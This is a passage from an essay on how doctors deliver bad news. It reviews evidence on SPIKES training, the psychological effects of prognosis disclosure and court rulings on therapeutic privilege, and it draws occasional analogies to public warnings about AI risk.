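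Courses based on SPIKES did better than the rest, with an effect of 1.14 compared with 0.52. This is weaker evidence for SPIKES than it looks, because the studies differed in many ways besides the protocol, and Johnson and Panagioti had little information on how closely each course followed it. Observers also often scored doctors against a list of desirable behaviours, which may favour doctors who have just learned a list of steps. *Teaching students to break bad news*, an Australian Catholic University guide for its lecturers, draws on a 2026 review by McMullin and colleagues in which training raised medical students' skill by 1.09 standard deviations. The guide concludes that no framework has been convincingly shown to work better than the others. Practice with actors did not clearly work better than lectures and videos.

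A larger problem is that improvement with actors may not carry over to real patients on a busy ward. *The effect of communication skills training for generalist palliative care providers* (2017) reviewed 14 randomized trials of training in end-of-life conversations. Training improved doctors' and nurses' behavior by 0.50 standard deviations with simulated patients but by only 0.21 with real ones, and the smaller estimate was compatible with no effect. Feedback on recordings of the trainees' own consultations looked more promising, since two courses that used it produced moderate gains in empathy with real patients.

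This kind of feedback is hard to organise. In *Training to Promote Empathic Communication in Graduate Medical Education*, researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee doctors to ordinary teaching or to a workshop followed by feedback at the bedside. Nearly everyone assigned to the workshop completed it, but only 42% of those who did went on to complete the bedside part. The course raised the number of good communication behaviours by 33%, again with simulated patients.

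### What happens to the patients

Very few researchers have tested whether any of this helps patients. Stovall (2015), in *Oncology Communication Skills Training*, cites a review of 245 publications on breaking bad news about cancer. Of these, 41 tested an intervention, and only four of those measured a patient outcome. Of the 17 studies that Johnson and Panagioti pooled, one measured patients' depression or anxiety.

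That one was a randomized trial in Japan, which Stovall describes. Maiko Fujimori and colleagues assigned 30 oncologists to a two-day workshop or to no training, and collected questionnaires from 1,192 of their patients. The workshop taught SHARE, a protocol the team had built from surveys of what Japanese patients wanted. Patients of the trained oncologists were less depressed and trusted their doctor more, but they were no less anxious and no more satisfied with how the doctor communicated. Johnson and Panagioti put the combined effect on depression and anxiety at a small 0.17 standard deviations.

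Only 30 of the 153 oncologists at the two hospitals agreed to take part, so the participants probably already cared about communication. Critics also pointed out that the team recruited any eligible patient, including people who were not about to get bad news.

Randy Curtis of the University of Washington and colleagues published a larger trial in JAMA in 2013, with worse results. They randomly assigned 391 trainee doctors and 81 trainee nurse practitioners to their usual education or to eight four-hour sessions of practice with simulated patients. Then they surveyed the trainees' seriously ill patients and the patients' families. Patients rated the quality of communication at 6.5 out of 10 for the trained group and 6.3 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Families noticed no difference either. The trained group's patients reported more symptoms of depression, scoring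 10.0 on a scale from 0 to 24, compared with 8.8 for the others. After statistical adjustment the gap was 2.2 points, with a range of uncertainty from 0.6 to 3.8.

Alex Smith, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, discussed possible explanations on the blog GeriPal. Patients may be poor judges of communication, though he doubted it. The course may have been too short, or the survey may have come too late. He found it more plausible that talking to an actor is different from talking to a patient. The rise in depression was concentrated among patients of interns, the most junior doctors. Smith suspected that the course gave interns the confidence to start conversations about dying, but not the skill to finish them during a shift with a pager going off every few minutes.

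His explanation fits the other evidence, since confidence is one of the things that training raises most reliably. But the trial can't confirm it, because depression was a secondary outcome and only 44% of the patients replied. Patients' ratings also can't show whether the trained group gave more bad news or gave the same news less well. These possibilities have opposite implications, because some sadness may be unavoidable when patients learn the truth, whereas better delivery could prevent the sadness that a clumsy conversation causes. In an interview for *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, Curtis agreed with an editorial that called for new teaching methods and repeated checks on whether they work.

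The two trials do not strictly contradict each other. Fujimori's team trained volunteer specialists in what local patients had said they wanted, while Curtis's team trained beginners who cared for people with many different illnesses. The 2017 review, which pooled trials with staff who were not palliative care specialists, found no clear overall effect on patients. Training seems to make doctors more confident and better at the skills it teaches, but its benefit to patients seems to be small or to depend heavily on who gets the training. Neither trial was designed to measure whether patients understood their prognosis better, the main thing an honest conversation should achieve.

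### What patients say they want

Another way to test a protocol is to ask patients about the conversation they had. In *Breaking bad news*, Seifart and colleagues (2014) gave 350 German cancer patients a questionnaire, built around the six steps, about how a doctor had told them their diagnosis and how they would have liked to hear it. Only 46.2% were completely satisfied. Those who rated the conversation higher tended to feel better afterwards, but the correlation was weak (−0.26, or about 7% of the variation). The effect may also run the other way, since people in distress may remember the conversation more harshly.

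The study did not establish that the doctors had followed SPIKES, although Reuters Health reported it as though they had and more than half the patients had still been dissatisfied. Bär (2019), in *Breaking Bad News*, a doctoral thesis based on the same survey, points out that nobody knew whether German doctors used SPIKES in practice, although medical schools taught it. The 46% therefore describes ordinary practice in two clinics. SPIKES may not be common elsewhere either. In a 2023 and 2024 survey of 221 Italian doctors and nurses working with cancer and blood diseases, 63.8% did not know the method (*Healthcare Professionals Describe Difficulties Encountered When Breaking Bad News to Oncology Patients*).

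The German patients' priorities are a better test of the protocol's content. Of the ten items they rated most important, Reuters Health reports, five concerned the information itself, three the end of the conversation and two the setting. None concerned the questions beforehand or the response to emotion, on which SPIKES courses spend so much effort. The widest gap between what patients wanted and what they got was in information about their prognosis. Empathy may still matter, since people may notice it only when it is missing. But a doctor who responded perfectly to Ruth's tears and then avoided the question of how long she had would have failed to give her the information these patients missed most.

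Baile replied that patients often forget what a doctor told them at diagnosis, so their reports may not match what happened. He is right about memory, but that doesn't mean the doctors succeeded in informing their patients. Patients who can't remember hearing their prognosis don't have the information, whoever is at fault.

### A checklist for a single conversation?

The most common complaint about SPIKES is that it turns a human encounter into a checklist. In *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, many German patients valued the protocol as a way for the doctor to prepare and avoid misunderstandings, but some worried that following strict steps would make doctor and patient strangers to each other. Baile and colleagues had anticipated this in 2000, when they asked doctors to follow the patient's reactions and not a "rigid recipe".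 ACU's guide similarly calls a framework a scaffold and not a script. This flexibility is reasonable, since a beginner will probably do better with a list and can rely on it less with experience. But it also makes the protocol harder to test, because any failure can be blamed on following it too literally.

A second complaint is that doctors designed SPIKES for doctors. Its first trials measured doctors' confidence, and Bär notes that guidelines of this kind rest more on expert opinion than on tested findings. Patients might have added an offer to help the patient tell other people the news, which appears in Australian guidelines from 1995 that patients helped doctors and nurses write. SPIKES has no such step, though Ruth will have to tell her daughter that evening.

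The third and most serious complaint is that SPIKES covers one meeting, while people come to terms with a bad prognosis over months. Seifart's team recommended splitting the conversation into two visits, because many patients felt unable to make decisions in the first. Juliet Jacobsen, a palliative care specialist in Boston, told Reuters Health that patients need to have these conversations "over and over again". Baile doesn't dispute this, and told The ASCO Post that breaking the news is "just one piece" of a process that also includes answering harder questions later, such as "Am I going to die?"

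Doctors have since built on the protocol to fill some of these gaps. *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (McCollom and Tsang, 2026) lists versions for emergency departments and for the diagnosis of dementia, and a successor called REMAP for conversations that continue as an illness changes. In REMAP the doctor explains that the situation has changed, expects an emotional response, asks what matters most to the patient, and then proposes a plan that fits those priorities. The doctor discusses treatment last, as in SPIKES, but returns to the patient's goals whenever the illness progresses.

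McCollom and Tsang also note that electronic health records now often release test results to patients automatically, which the protocol's designers could not have planned for. Ruth might read her scan report on her phone before her doctor has opened it. The Knowledge step would then come first, with nobody there to ask what she expected or how much she wanted to know. Much the same happened to people who came across Coxon's posts about AI. McCollom and Tsang advise doctors to ask patients in advance how they want to receive results, and to help anxious patients choose someone else to read the results first.

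## Does hearing bad news harm people?

The old case for hiding the truth from patients depended on the claim that hearing it harms them. If this is true, Ruth is in danger when she opens her scan report alone on her phone. For centuries doctors supported the claim with anecdotes, such as Holmes's story about the young man with tuberculosis. Researchers have since looked for the harm using population registers, interviews and a few randomised experiments, and some of these studies have found it.

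### The week after a diagnosis

The most alarming evidence is in *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis* (2012), in which Fang Fang and colleagues used records on 6,073,240 Swedes from 1991 to 2006 to compare newly diagnosed cancer patients with people who had no cancer. In the first week after diagnosis, the patients were 12.6 times as likely to die by suicide and 5.6 times as likely to die of cardiovascular disease. Both risks fell quickly, but the suicide risk over the whole first year was still 3.1 times as high.

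In absolute numbers, 29 patients killed themselves in that first week, or about one in 21,000 newly diagnosed patients by the study's rates. Cardiovascular deaths were far more common, at 1,318, or about one patient in 450. If the comparison with cancer-free people is fair, more than a thousand of these deaths were beyond the number expected in an ordinary week.

It is harder to say whether the news or the disease killed these people. Murray Mittleman, one of the researchers, thought it was the news. He said in Harvard School of Public Health's *Cancer patients at increased risk for suicide, cardiac deaths* that the study was really looking at "the psychological stress associated with receiving the news". This is a natural explanation for the suicides, though pain and illness can also drive people to despair. For the cardiovascular deaths, the disease is a serious alternative explanation.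 Cancer makes blood clot more easily, and the tests and operations around a diagnosis strain the heart. Some patients also learn that they have cancer only because they are already in hospital. For example, a man admitted with a failing heart may have a scan that happens to show a tumour, then die of his heart condition three days later.

Fang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by also comparing each patient who died with the same patient at a different time. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as smoking or poverty, and the results largely held up. But it can't separate the effect of the news from the effects of other things that changed around the time of diagnosis, such as the patient's illness and hospital care. The risk rose most for cancers with a poor outlook, including those of the brain, liver, pancreas and lung, and least for skin cancer.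 This may be because worse news does more damage, but cancers with a poor outlook also tend to make people sickest by the time doctors find them.

To justify concealment, a doctor would need to compare patients who heard their diagnosis with patients who had the same cancer but were not told. The Swedish study has no such second group. Patients who were not told would still have had the disease and the operations, and many would have guessed their diagnosis. The study does show that the days after a diagnosis are dangerous, which is a good reason not to leave people alone with the news.

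### Bad news without the disease

One way to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the illness is to give the news to people who are not ill. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies of what happens when doctors tell patients with incurable cancer about their outlook. In two of these, both experiments, healthy women watched a filmed consultation in which a doctor said that a cancer could not be cured. In the first, with 50 Dutch women, the skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweating and is a common measure of stress, rose at that moment. In the second, with 60 Italian women, changes in heart rhythm also suggested stress in some of them.

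None of these women had cancer, so the words alone had produced a physical response. The response was small, and sweaty palms are much less serious than a heart attack. But the women were watching a film about somebody else, and hearing the same news about oneself is presumably worse.

In both experiments, some of the women saw a version in which the doctor went on to promise the patient support. In the Dutch experiment, these women calmed down faster and remembered more of the information. In the Italian one, they thought the doctor was more empathic, but the team found no difference in memory.

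A third experiment tested whether numbers frighten people. It involved 104 women, about half of whom had breast cancer or had survived it. Women who heard explicit survival figures felt less uncertain than women who heard vaguer language, and they were no more anxious. Adding reassurance lowered both anxiety and uncertainty. However, women who habitually seek out detailed information were more anxious and uncertain than other women after hearing the explicit version. Doctors usually take a request for details as a sign that the patient can cope with them, but this result suggests they should still ask how the patient is doing afterwards.

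### Patients who heard how long they had

Studies of patients mostly find that hearing bad news does them no measurable harm, but the evidence is weaker than people who cite it tend to suggest. Much of it comes from one American project, Coping with Cancer, which interviewed people with advanced cancer at several clinics between 2002 and 2008 and then followed them.

The project's first major report, in 2008, covered 332 patients who died a median of 4.4 months after joining. When interviewed, 37% said they had discussed with a doctor the care they would want if they were dying. Of these patients, 8.3% had major depression, compared with 5.8% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. In their final week, 1.6% of those who had talked were on a ventilator, compared with 11.0% of those who had not, and 4.1% went into intensive care, compared with 12.4%. These comparisons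 allow for differences in how ill the patients were.

The effects seemed to reach families too. Patients who had more aggressive treatment in their last week had a worse quality of life, and the relatives who had cared for them had about three times the odds of major depression some six months after the death. Because the researchers did not assign anyone to have a frank talk, we can't be sure that these talks led to gentler care, or that gentler care kept relatives healthier. Patients who already wanted less treatment may have been the ones to bring it up.

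The question in the interview also concerned wishes about care, so a patient could answer yes without having heard a forecast. In a 2015 study from the same project, which van der Velden's team included in their review, Andrea Enzinger and colleagues asked 590 patients more directly whether a doctor had told them how much time they had left. Although 71% wanted to know, only 17.6% recalled being given an estimate. Those who did were more realistic, expecting to live a median of 12 months, while patients who recalled no estimate expected 48. The actual median survival was 5.4 months. Even the informed patients were hopeful, since the typical estimate they remembered was six months.

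Patients who recalled an estimate trusted and respected their doctors as much as the others did, and were no more anxious. They were sadder in the raw figures, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, type of cancer, severity of illness and other factors.

Readers should be cautious about this reassuring result because "no significant difference" covers a wide range of possibilities. In the 2008 study, the odds of major depression among patients who had talked could have been anywhere from about half to more than three times the odds among those who had not. In the 2015 study, the range ran from slightly lower odds to about four times higher. Both studies rule out a very large increase in depression, but neither rules out a moderate one, and the rise in depression in Randy Curtis's training trial is a reason to take that possibility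 seriously. The two studies also drew on the same pool of patients, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

The other difficulty is that doctors choose whom to tell. Derry, Reid and Prigerson (2019), in *Advanced cancer patients' understanding of prognostic information*, point out that doctors may say less to patients who are already distressed, and that these patients may be afraid to ask. If so, the patients who hear the truth were calmer to begin with, and telling will look safer than it is. But doctors are also more likely to have the conversation with patients close to death, who have more reason to be sad, and this makes telling look more harmful than it is. In the 2008 study, patients who had this conversation lived a median of 95 days after the interview, and the others 154. Researchers can adjust for how ill patients are, because clinics record it, but adjusting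 for how well they would have taken the news is much harder.

The rest of the evidence in van der Velden's review is mixed. In one study of 86 men with advanced cancer, those who reported a full discussion of their life expectancy were less depressed. But among men who expected to die soon, those whose oncologists reported a full discussion were more anxious. In another study, patients who asked for cure rates or survival estimates and got them were more distressed than patients who didn't ask. The fear that honesty drives patients away has the least support. One team recorded the consultations of 265 patients, so it didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Patients who had discussed their prognosis had no weaker a relationship with their oncologist a week later, and a somewhat stronger one three months later.

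Patients in the review also rated how doctors' behavior affected their hope. Habits they did not find hopeful included using euphemisms, seeming nervous, and telling the family first, which Percival had recommended as a kindness.

### Learning about a disease that has not started

Most people who hear a warning about AI are healthy, and the warning concerns something that may or may not happen to them years from now. Their situation is closer to receiving a genetic test result than a diagnosis of terminal cancer. Researchers have also studied genetic testing in a randomised trial.

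The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain. Doctors had discouraged testing for it, partly because there was little anyone could do with the result. In the REVEAL trial, published in 2009, researchers tested 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's. They randomly chose who would learn the result, so doctors could not have favored calmer people. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test.

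But many of those who learned their result had good news, and an average can hide the effect on those who had bad news. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a review from 2016, describes a smaller study from 2005 in which 8 of 27 carriers of the variant said they felt depressed a month after hearing their result, and 4 still did after ten months. None of the 49 people without the variant felt depressed, and 36 of them were relieved.

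The review also describes interviews with participants in the first round of REVEAL. Some carriers called their results "frightening" or "depressing", but 4 of the 17 were relieved because their risk was lower than they had assumed. Buckman's definition of bad news predicts this. Similarly, someone who had assumed that AI would certainly kill everyone might be relieved to hear Hubinger say only that the chance was more than 10%.

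The volunteers were also unusually well equipped to cope. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a 2022 review, notes that the REVEAL studies excluded people with serious anxiety or depression and that participants were mostly female and well educated. The studies also followed them for no more than a year. The review reports a harm that a mood questionnaire would not detect: people who learned that they carried the variant thought their memory was worse, and did worse on memory tests. However, carriers were also more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance, which is a sensible use of the information.

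*Dementia risk communication* (2021), a manual for clinics that assess people's risk of dementia, similarly concludes from later research that learning an Alzheimer's test result did not usually cause short-term psychological harm, provided that people first had some education about the test and a psychological check. The manual warns against applying this finding to the general population and notes that no existing procedure told people the exact size of their risk over a stated period. Hubinger gave the public a minimum figure for the risk over a stated period.

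Huntington's disease is a harsher case. It is a fatal brain disease with no cure, and almost everyone who carries the gene for it develops it. When clinics began to offer testing, doctors worried that people with bad results would kill themselves. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts* (Almqvist et al., 1999) surveyed testing centres around the world. Of the 4,527 people who had taken the test, 44 (just under 1%) had gone on to attempt suicide, die by suicide or enter a psychiatric hospital. Five people, about one in 900 of those tested, died by suicide.

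The result was better than many had feared, but the study has no comparison group. Huntington's can itself cause depression, and people who grew up watching a parent die of it may be at risk whether or not they take the test. The centres could also report only the cases they knew about. The 4,527 included people who learned that they did not have the gene, so the rate among those with bad results may have been higher. Nearly all had decided to find out, usually with counselling, whereas many others at risk prefer not to know. The studies are good evidence that prepared volunteers can cope with frightening forecasts, but much weaker evidence about people who come across one by chance, such as on their phones.

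### Parents who talked about death, and parents who did not

Bad news can distress the person who hears it, but silence can also hurt people, usually later. The best-known attempt to measure this is a Swedish study of bereaved parents. CBS News reports that Ulrika Kreicbergs, as a young nurse in the early 1990s, worked with three dying boys whose families and doctors avoided talking about their deaths. She later traced the parents of 368 children who had died of cancer and asked whether they had ever talked about death with their child.

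About 80% of the parents replied, and 429 said whether they had talked with their child about death. None of the 147 who had talked about it regretted doing so. Of the 258 who had not, 69 (27%) wished they had. Among those who had sensed that their child knew he or she was dying, nearly half regretted saying nothing.

No parent in the first group regretted talking, but these parents had chosen to talk. Parents who thought that their child could not bear the conversation presumably didn't have it, and might have regretted it if they had. The questionnaire was also given years later, when parents may have made peace with what they did. Mark Ebell gave the evidence a low grade, level 4, in a summary for the American Academy of Family Physicians. The most important limitation is that nobody could ask the children, and a parent's peace of mind is a poor guide to whether the child was frightened.

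Lawrence Wolfe, a children's cancer specialist, wrote the editorial published with the study. "This is not dogma," he said in *Discussing Death with a Dying Child*. He thought the study could reassure parents who wanted to talk with their child about death, without obliging every family to do so.

### Satisfied patients who have misunderstood

Silence can harm people without causing them regret, because some never find out what they were missing. In 2012 Jane Weeks and colleagues published a study of patients with advanced lung or bowel cancer who were receiving chemotherapy that could prolong their lives or ease their symptoms but was very unlikely to cure them. Kyle Edmonds, a palliative care physician, reports in *The collusion in discussing prognosis with cancer patients* (2026) that 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the bowel cancer patients did not understand that the treatment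 would not cure them. *Discussions of Life Expectancy and Changes in Illness Understanding* (2016) cites the same percentages for patients who believed that the chemotherapy was meant to cure them, which is a stronger claim because a patient can fail to rule out a cure without expecting one.

A more troubling result is that patients who rated their doctor's communication highest were more likely to be wrong about the treatment. Doctors who sound optimistic may earn better ratings and leave patients with false hopes. Or patients who understand that they are dying may feel less warmly towards the person who told them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one, satisfaction is a bad measure of whether a conversation was honest.

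Edmonds blames a kind of collusion between doctor and patient. The doctor knows the illness will kill the patient, the patient suspects it, and neither wants to say so. They talk about the next scan and the next drug instead, and both leave feeling the visit went well. "We don't tell them the truth; we tell them the plan," he writes. He cites a survey in which 60% of doctors found it stressful and difficult to estimate survival. Doctors say they stay quiet to protect the patient's hope or because the patient didn't ask. Edmonds regards both reasons as excuses, since patients can't make decisions about a future they don't know is coming.

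He is less careful about the evidence on harm. He writes that researchers tested directly whether the truth crushes hope, and that informed patients fared no worse psychologically. But the studies of real patients described above were mostly observational, and their results do not rule out moderate harm. His argument does not depend on that claim, because even if some informed patients become more depressed, they also get to decide how to spend their remaining months. He mentions a survey of 179 people making decisions for relatives in intensive care. 93% of them said that avoiding the subject of prognosis was an unacceptable way to keep up hope.

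Telling a patient once may not be enough to correct the misunderstanding. The 2016 study followed 178 patients whose doctors expected them to die within six months. Those who had recently discussed their life expectancy understood their illness better afterwards, but those whose only discussion was further in the past did not improve. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* (2026), a review of attempts to improve patients' understanding, found some of the most promising results in a trial where staff first checked whether patients were ready to hear about their prognosis, then kept correcting misconceptions as they arose.

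Something like this collusion could develop between AI companies and the public. A company that answers every question about catastrophe by describing its safety programme is acting like a doctor who talks only about the treatment plan. Its customers find the products useful, which gives them a reason not to press for more.

### Believing a forecast and being frightened by it

After Coxon's posts in September 2026, newspapers reported that people were bringing fears about AI to therapy. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who told the New York Times that discussing such worries was now a regular part of her working day. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that clients outside the technology industry had the same fears. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote about "techistential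 dread", his term for the dizziness of not knowing whether a new technology will help or hurt.

These reports are a reason to look for harm, but they can't show how common it is. Therapists see people who are already distressed, and a therapist in Silicon Valley sees many whose jobs depend on AI. A client who worries about AI may be thinking of losing a job, a child's education or human extinction. The same ambiguity affects the claim in Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) that one American in four feels anxious about AI, since the article opens with irritations such as cluttered apps and customer service chatbots. Thriveworks also sells therapy, so it has an interest in the result.

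The polls on extinction are clearer about their subject, but they measure what people believe. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, collects several. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Public First asked 2,064 adults a similar question for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity.

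The blog post presents this as a rise in belief caused by the events of that week. That may be right, but the two polls used different questions and scales. The 63% includes the 26% of respondents who chose "moderate", a weaker answer than "somewhat likely". Counting only those who called the risk significant or almost certain gives 37%, which would make belief appear to have fallen. A proper test would ask similar samples the same question before and after the warnings.

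Most Americans went on with their lives, and SmarterArticles doubts that people who really expected extinction would do so. It points out that 85% of chatbot users in the 2025 survey found the products at least somewhat helpful, and that AI did not appear among the national worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey, where healthcare ranked first. But Gallup offered a list of 16 problems that did not include AI, so nobody could have chosen it.

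The medical studies suggest a simpler explanation, that believing a forecast and being distressed by it are separate. Cancer patients who had heard an estimate of how long they would live expected to die years sooner than those who had not, yet they were not clearly more depressed. Ozy Brennan's interviewees were calm about a forecast they fully believed. People can also lie awake over a risk they would put at one in a thousand. So a pollster who finds that 63% of people see a risk has learned very little about how many of them are suffering.

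To measure distress, researchers could recruit people who had paid little attention to the subject, randomly give some of them an extinction forecast to read and others an ordinary news story, and then ask about their anxiety, mood and sleep over the next few months. REVEAL is a good model, but the new trial would need many more people. REVEAL's 162 participants were enough to detect a change in average mood but far too few to detect rare crises. If a warning caused a crisis in one reader in a thousand, a trial of that size would probably miss it, even though 100,000 people would be affected in an audience of a hundred million.

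## When may a doctor withhold the truth?

Bad news may seriously harm a few patients, even if most cope with it. Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's claimed right to withhold information for that reason. It covers patients who are conscious, can make their own decisions and have not asked the doctor to withhold the details. Courts deal separately with patients who say they would rather not know, and with emergencies, in which a doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient without explaining anything.

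Doctors usually claim the privilege when a patient suffers a complication, learns that the doctor knew it could happen, and sues. The doctor argues that a warning would itself have been harmful. Cave (2017) notes in *The Ill-Informed*, a review of these cases, that lawyers had named the privilege before courts established the duty to which it is an exception. In 1960, the Supreme Court of Kansas thought that a doctor could probably withhold a diagnosis of cancer from an "unstable, temperamental or severely depressed patient" if hearing it would seriously endanger their recovery.

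### The surgeon who did not mention paralysis

In 1972 a federal appeals court in Washington decided *Canterbury v Spence*, a case that courts in several countries have since drawn on. Dr Spence had operated on the spine of a 19-year-old without telling him that about one in a hundred such operations leads to paralysis. The patient's mother testified that when she asked whether the operation was serious, Dr Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. Her son fell in hospital after the operation, and within hours he complained of paralysis. The appeals court left it to a jury to decide what had caused his injuries.

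Until then, most American courts had asked only whether a doctor told patients as much as other doctors did. The judges in Washington objected that this let the profession decide how much patients were entitled to know. They required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to have the treatment.

The judges also allowed an exception. Some patients become so ill or distraught on hearing of a risk that they can't decide rationally, or the treatment becomes harder, or they suffer psychological damage. A doctor may stay silent if, in his sound medical judgement, this would happen. But the judges limited this privilege because they worried that it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". The reaction the doctor foresees must threaten the patient's well-being, and even then he may have to tell a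 close relative instead. In court, he must produce the evidence for his decision, because he is usually the only person who has any.

The most important limit on therapeutic privilege is that a doctor may not stay silent merely because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thinks necessary. A risk matters to patients because it could change their minds. If changing their minds counted as harm, the privilege would cover almost every risk worth mentioning, and doctors would have the strongest reason to hide the most important ones.

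Dr Spence thought a warning would have been unwise, but the court found no evidence that this patient's emotional state justified concealment. It also saw no reason why he could not have told the mother.

### Ontario, London and Singapore

A court in Ontario went further in *Meyer Estate v Rogers* (1991), after a woman died from a reaction to the dye that doctors inject for some X-rays. The Supreme Court of Canada had remarked in 1980 that a doctor might be justified in withholding or generalising information if a patient was emotionally unable to cope with it. Justice Maloney held that this remark did not adopt or approve a therapeutic privilege in Canada. According to Cave, another Ontario court also rejected the privilege in *Pittman Estate v Bain*, where a doctor's silence about HIV in a married couple could endanger someone besides the patient.

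In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court kept the exception but narrowed it. Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, had told her obstetrician that she was anxious about a vaginal birth. The obstetrician did not tell her there was a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. They did get stuck, and her son has cerebral palsy. The obstetrician testified that she kept the shoulder risk from her patients because most would have asked for a caesarean, which she believed was against their interests.

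The judges said that a doctor may withhold a risk if he reasonably considers that disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", but not to prevent a choice he disagrees with. If the obstetrician thought caesareans were a mistake, she should have explained the risks of both kinds of birth and then argued for a vaginal one. Because the exception did not apply to the facts, the judges saw no need to specify what counts as serious detriment or whether other doctors' opinions would settle the matter.

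Singapore's Court of Appeal tried to define the scope of the privilege in *Hii Chii Kok* (2017). Mr Hii had undergone major surgery for two growths in his pancreas, which turned out not to be cancer. He lost because his doctors had told him about the uncertainty and his options, so the court discussed the privilege without needing to rule on it. Austin (2019) explains in *Hii Chii Kok v (1) Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* that the judges extended it to patients who have the mental capacity to decide but whose ability to do so is impaired "to an appreciable degree". They had in mind people with anxiety disorders, people to whom a doctor would find it extremely hard to explain the situation, and old people who are easily frightened out of fairly safe treatments that could greatly improve their lives. The treatment had to be beneficial and fairly low in risk, and the patient had to be likely to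 refuse it because of a misunderstanding that even suitable help would not clear up.

Most doctors have probably met someone like this, such as a man who is going blind but refuses a cataract operation because he has heard that it can go wrong. But the judges in Washington and London had excluded cases like his. The warning would do him little damage, and the doctor fears that he will refuse the operation. Koh, in *The Trojan Horse of Therapeutic Privilege in Hii Chii Kok*, points out that under Singapore's Mental Capacity Act nobody may treat a person as incapable merely for making an unwise decision. A doctor who relied on the privilege could prove much less than the Act requires and still escape liability. Koh cites a figure of about 10% for Singaporeans with an anxiety or depressive disorder, so the privilege might apply to many people. In 2020 Singapore's parliament replaced the court's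 test for medical advice with one that gives more weight to professional opinion.

### A defence that almost never succeeds

Few doctors have won a case by relying on this privilege. Cave finds no English case in which a court accepted it as a defence. The legal scholar Rachael Mulheron, whom Koh quotes, finds "one clear instance". Cave describes three successes elsewhere, including *Nishi v Hartwell* in Hawaii and *Dooley v Skodnek* in New York. In *Nishi*, a man with chest pains became paralysed after an X-ray procedure to look for an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. His doctors had not told him of the risk because he had high blood pressure and was already very frightened. In *Dooley*, the court accepted that a doctor might withhold information about psychiatric treatment, at least temporarily, while the patient was acutely ill.

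The third is the Australian case *Battersby v Tottman*. Mrs Battersby had a psychosis, and her doctor did not warn her that the drug Mellaril could damage her eyesight. If he had, she would probably have stopped taking it, which would have put her at significant risk of suicide. Many people would sympathise with the doctor, but his defence does not fit the rule in *Canterbury*, because the danger came from her refusing the drug, not from the shock of hearing about her eyes. The case therefore supports a wider privilege than most defenders of the privilege now want.

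Doctors may still use the privilege much more often than they defend it in court. Patients who never learn that a doctor withheld something can't sue over it. Under *Canterbury*, even those who find out have no case unless the undisclosed risk occurred and injured them.

### Who still allows it, and on what conditions

Professional bodies disagree about whether to keep the exception. The American Medical Association, whose 1847 code made it a duty to avoid depressing the patient's spirits, now calls it "ethically unacceptable" to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies when the patient can't make a decision. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Lisbon on the rights of patients allows doctors to withhold information in exceptional cases, when they have good reason to believe that disclosing it would seriously endanger the patient's life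 or health.

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, allowed them in its 2008 guidance to withhold information to prevent serious harm. Serious harm had to mean more than the patient becoming upset or refusing treatment. Austin noticed that the GMC had left this exception out of a draft revision, and took this as a sign that doctors no longer needed it. The GMC put it back in the final version, according to *GMC publish new consent guidance* (2020), a notice from a local medical committee. The GMC's *Decision making and consent* also warns that patients can come to serious harm if they don't get the information they need, so a doctor has to weigh the harm of telling against the harm of withholding.

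In China the exception is much broader. Under article 1,219 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, medical staff may inform close relatives instead when explaining things to the patient would be "inappropriate", a term nobody has defined. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* (Chen and Ye, 2026) cites a survey of 368 young Chinese doctors, most of whom complied when a family asked them to keep information from the patient, although many felt uncomfortable doing so. Chen and Ye conclude that doctors are treating a family's preference as if it were a medical reason.

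They propose to keep the exception and add three safeguards. A doctor could never conceal the diagnosis from a patient who asked for it. The doctor would have to expect serious and concrete harm from the disclosure itself, and fear that the patient would refuse treatment would not count. The doctor would also normally tell a close relative, write the reasons in the medical record, and reconsider the decision from time to time. Polish law similarly lets doctors withhold harmful information but requires them to give the diagnosis to patients who ask.

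The duty to record reasons is probably the most useful of these proposals, because a court or a colleague could check them. The duty to tell a relative is more doubtful. It might protect a patient who has nobody else to question the doctor, but it would also strengthen the habit of telling families first and letting them decide how much the patient may hear, which Chen and Ye set out to change.

Supporters of a narrow privilege agree on most of its conditions. The harm must be serious and specific, and must come from hearing the information. The doctor may not use the privilege merely to prevent a refusal, although the Singapore judges partly departed from this condition. She must also answer truthfully if the patient asks. This last condition gives the least protection to patients who, like Cook with his follow-up X-ray, don't know there is anything to ask about.

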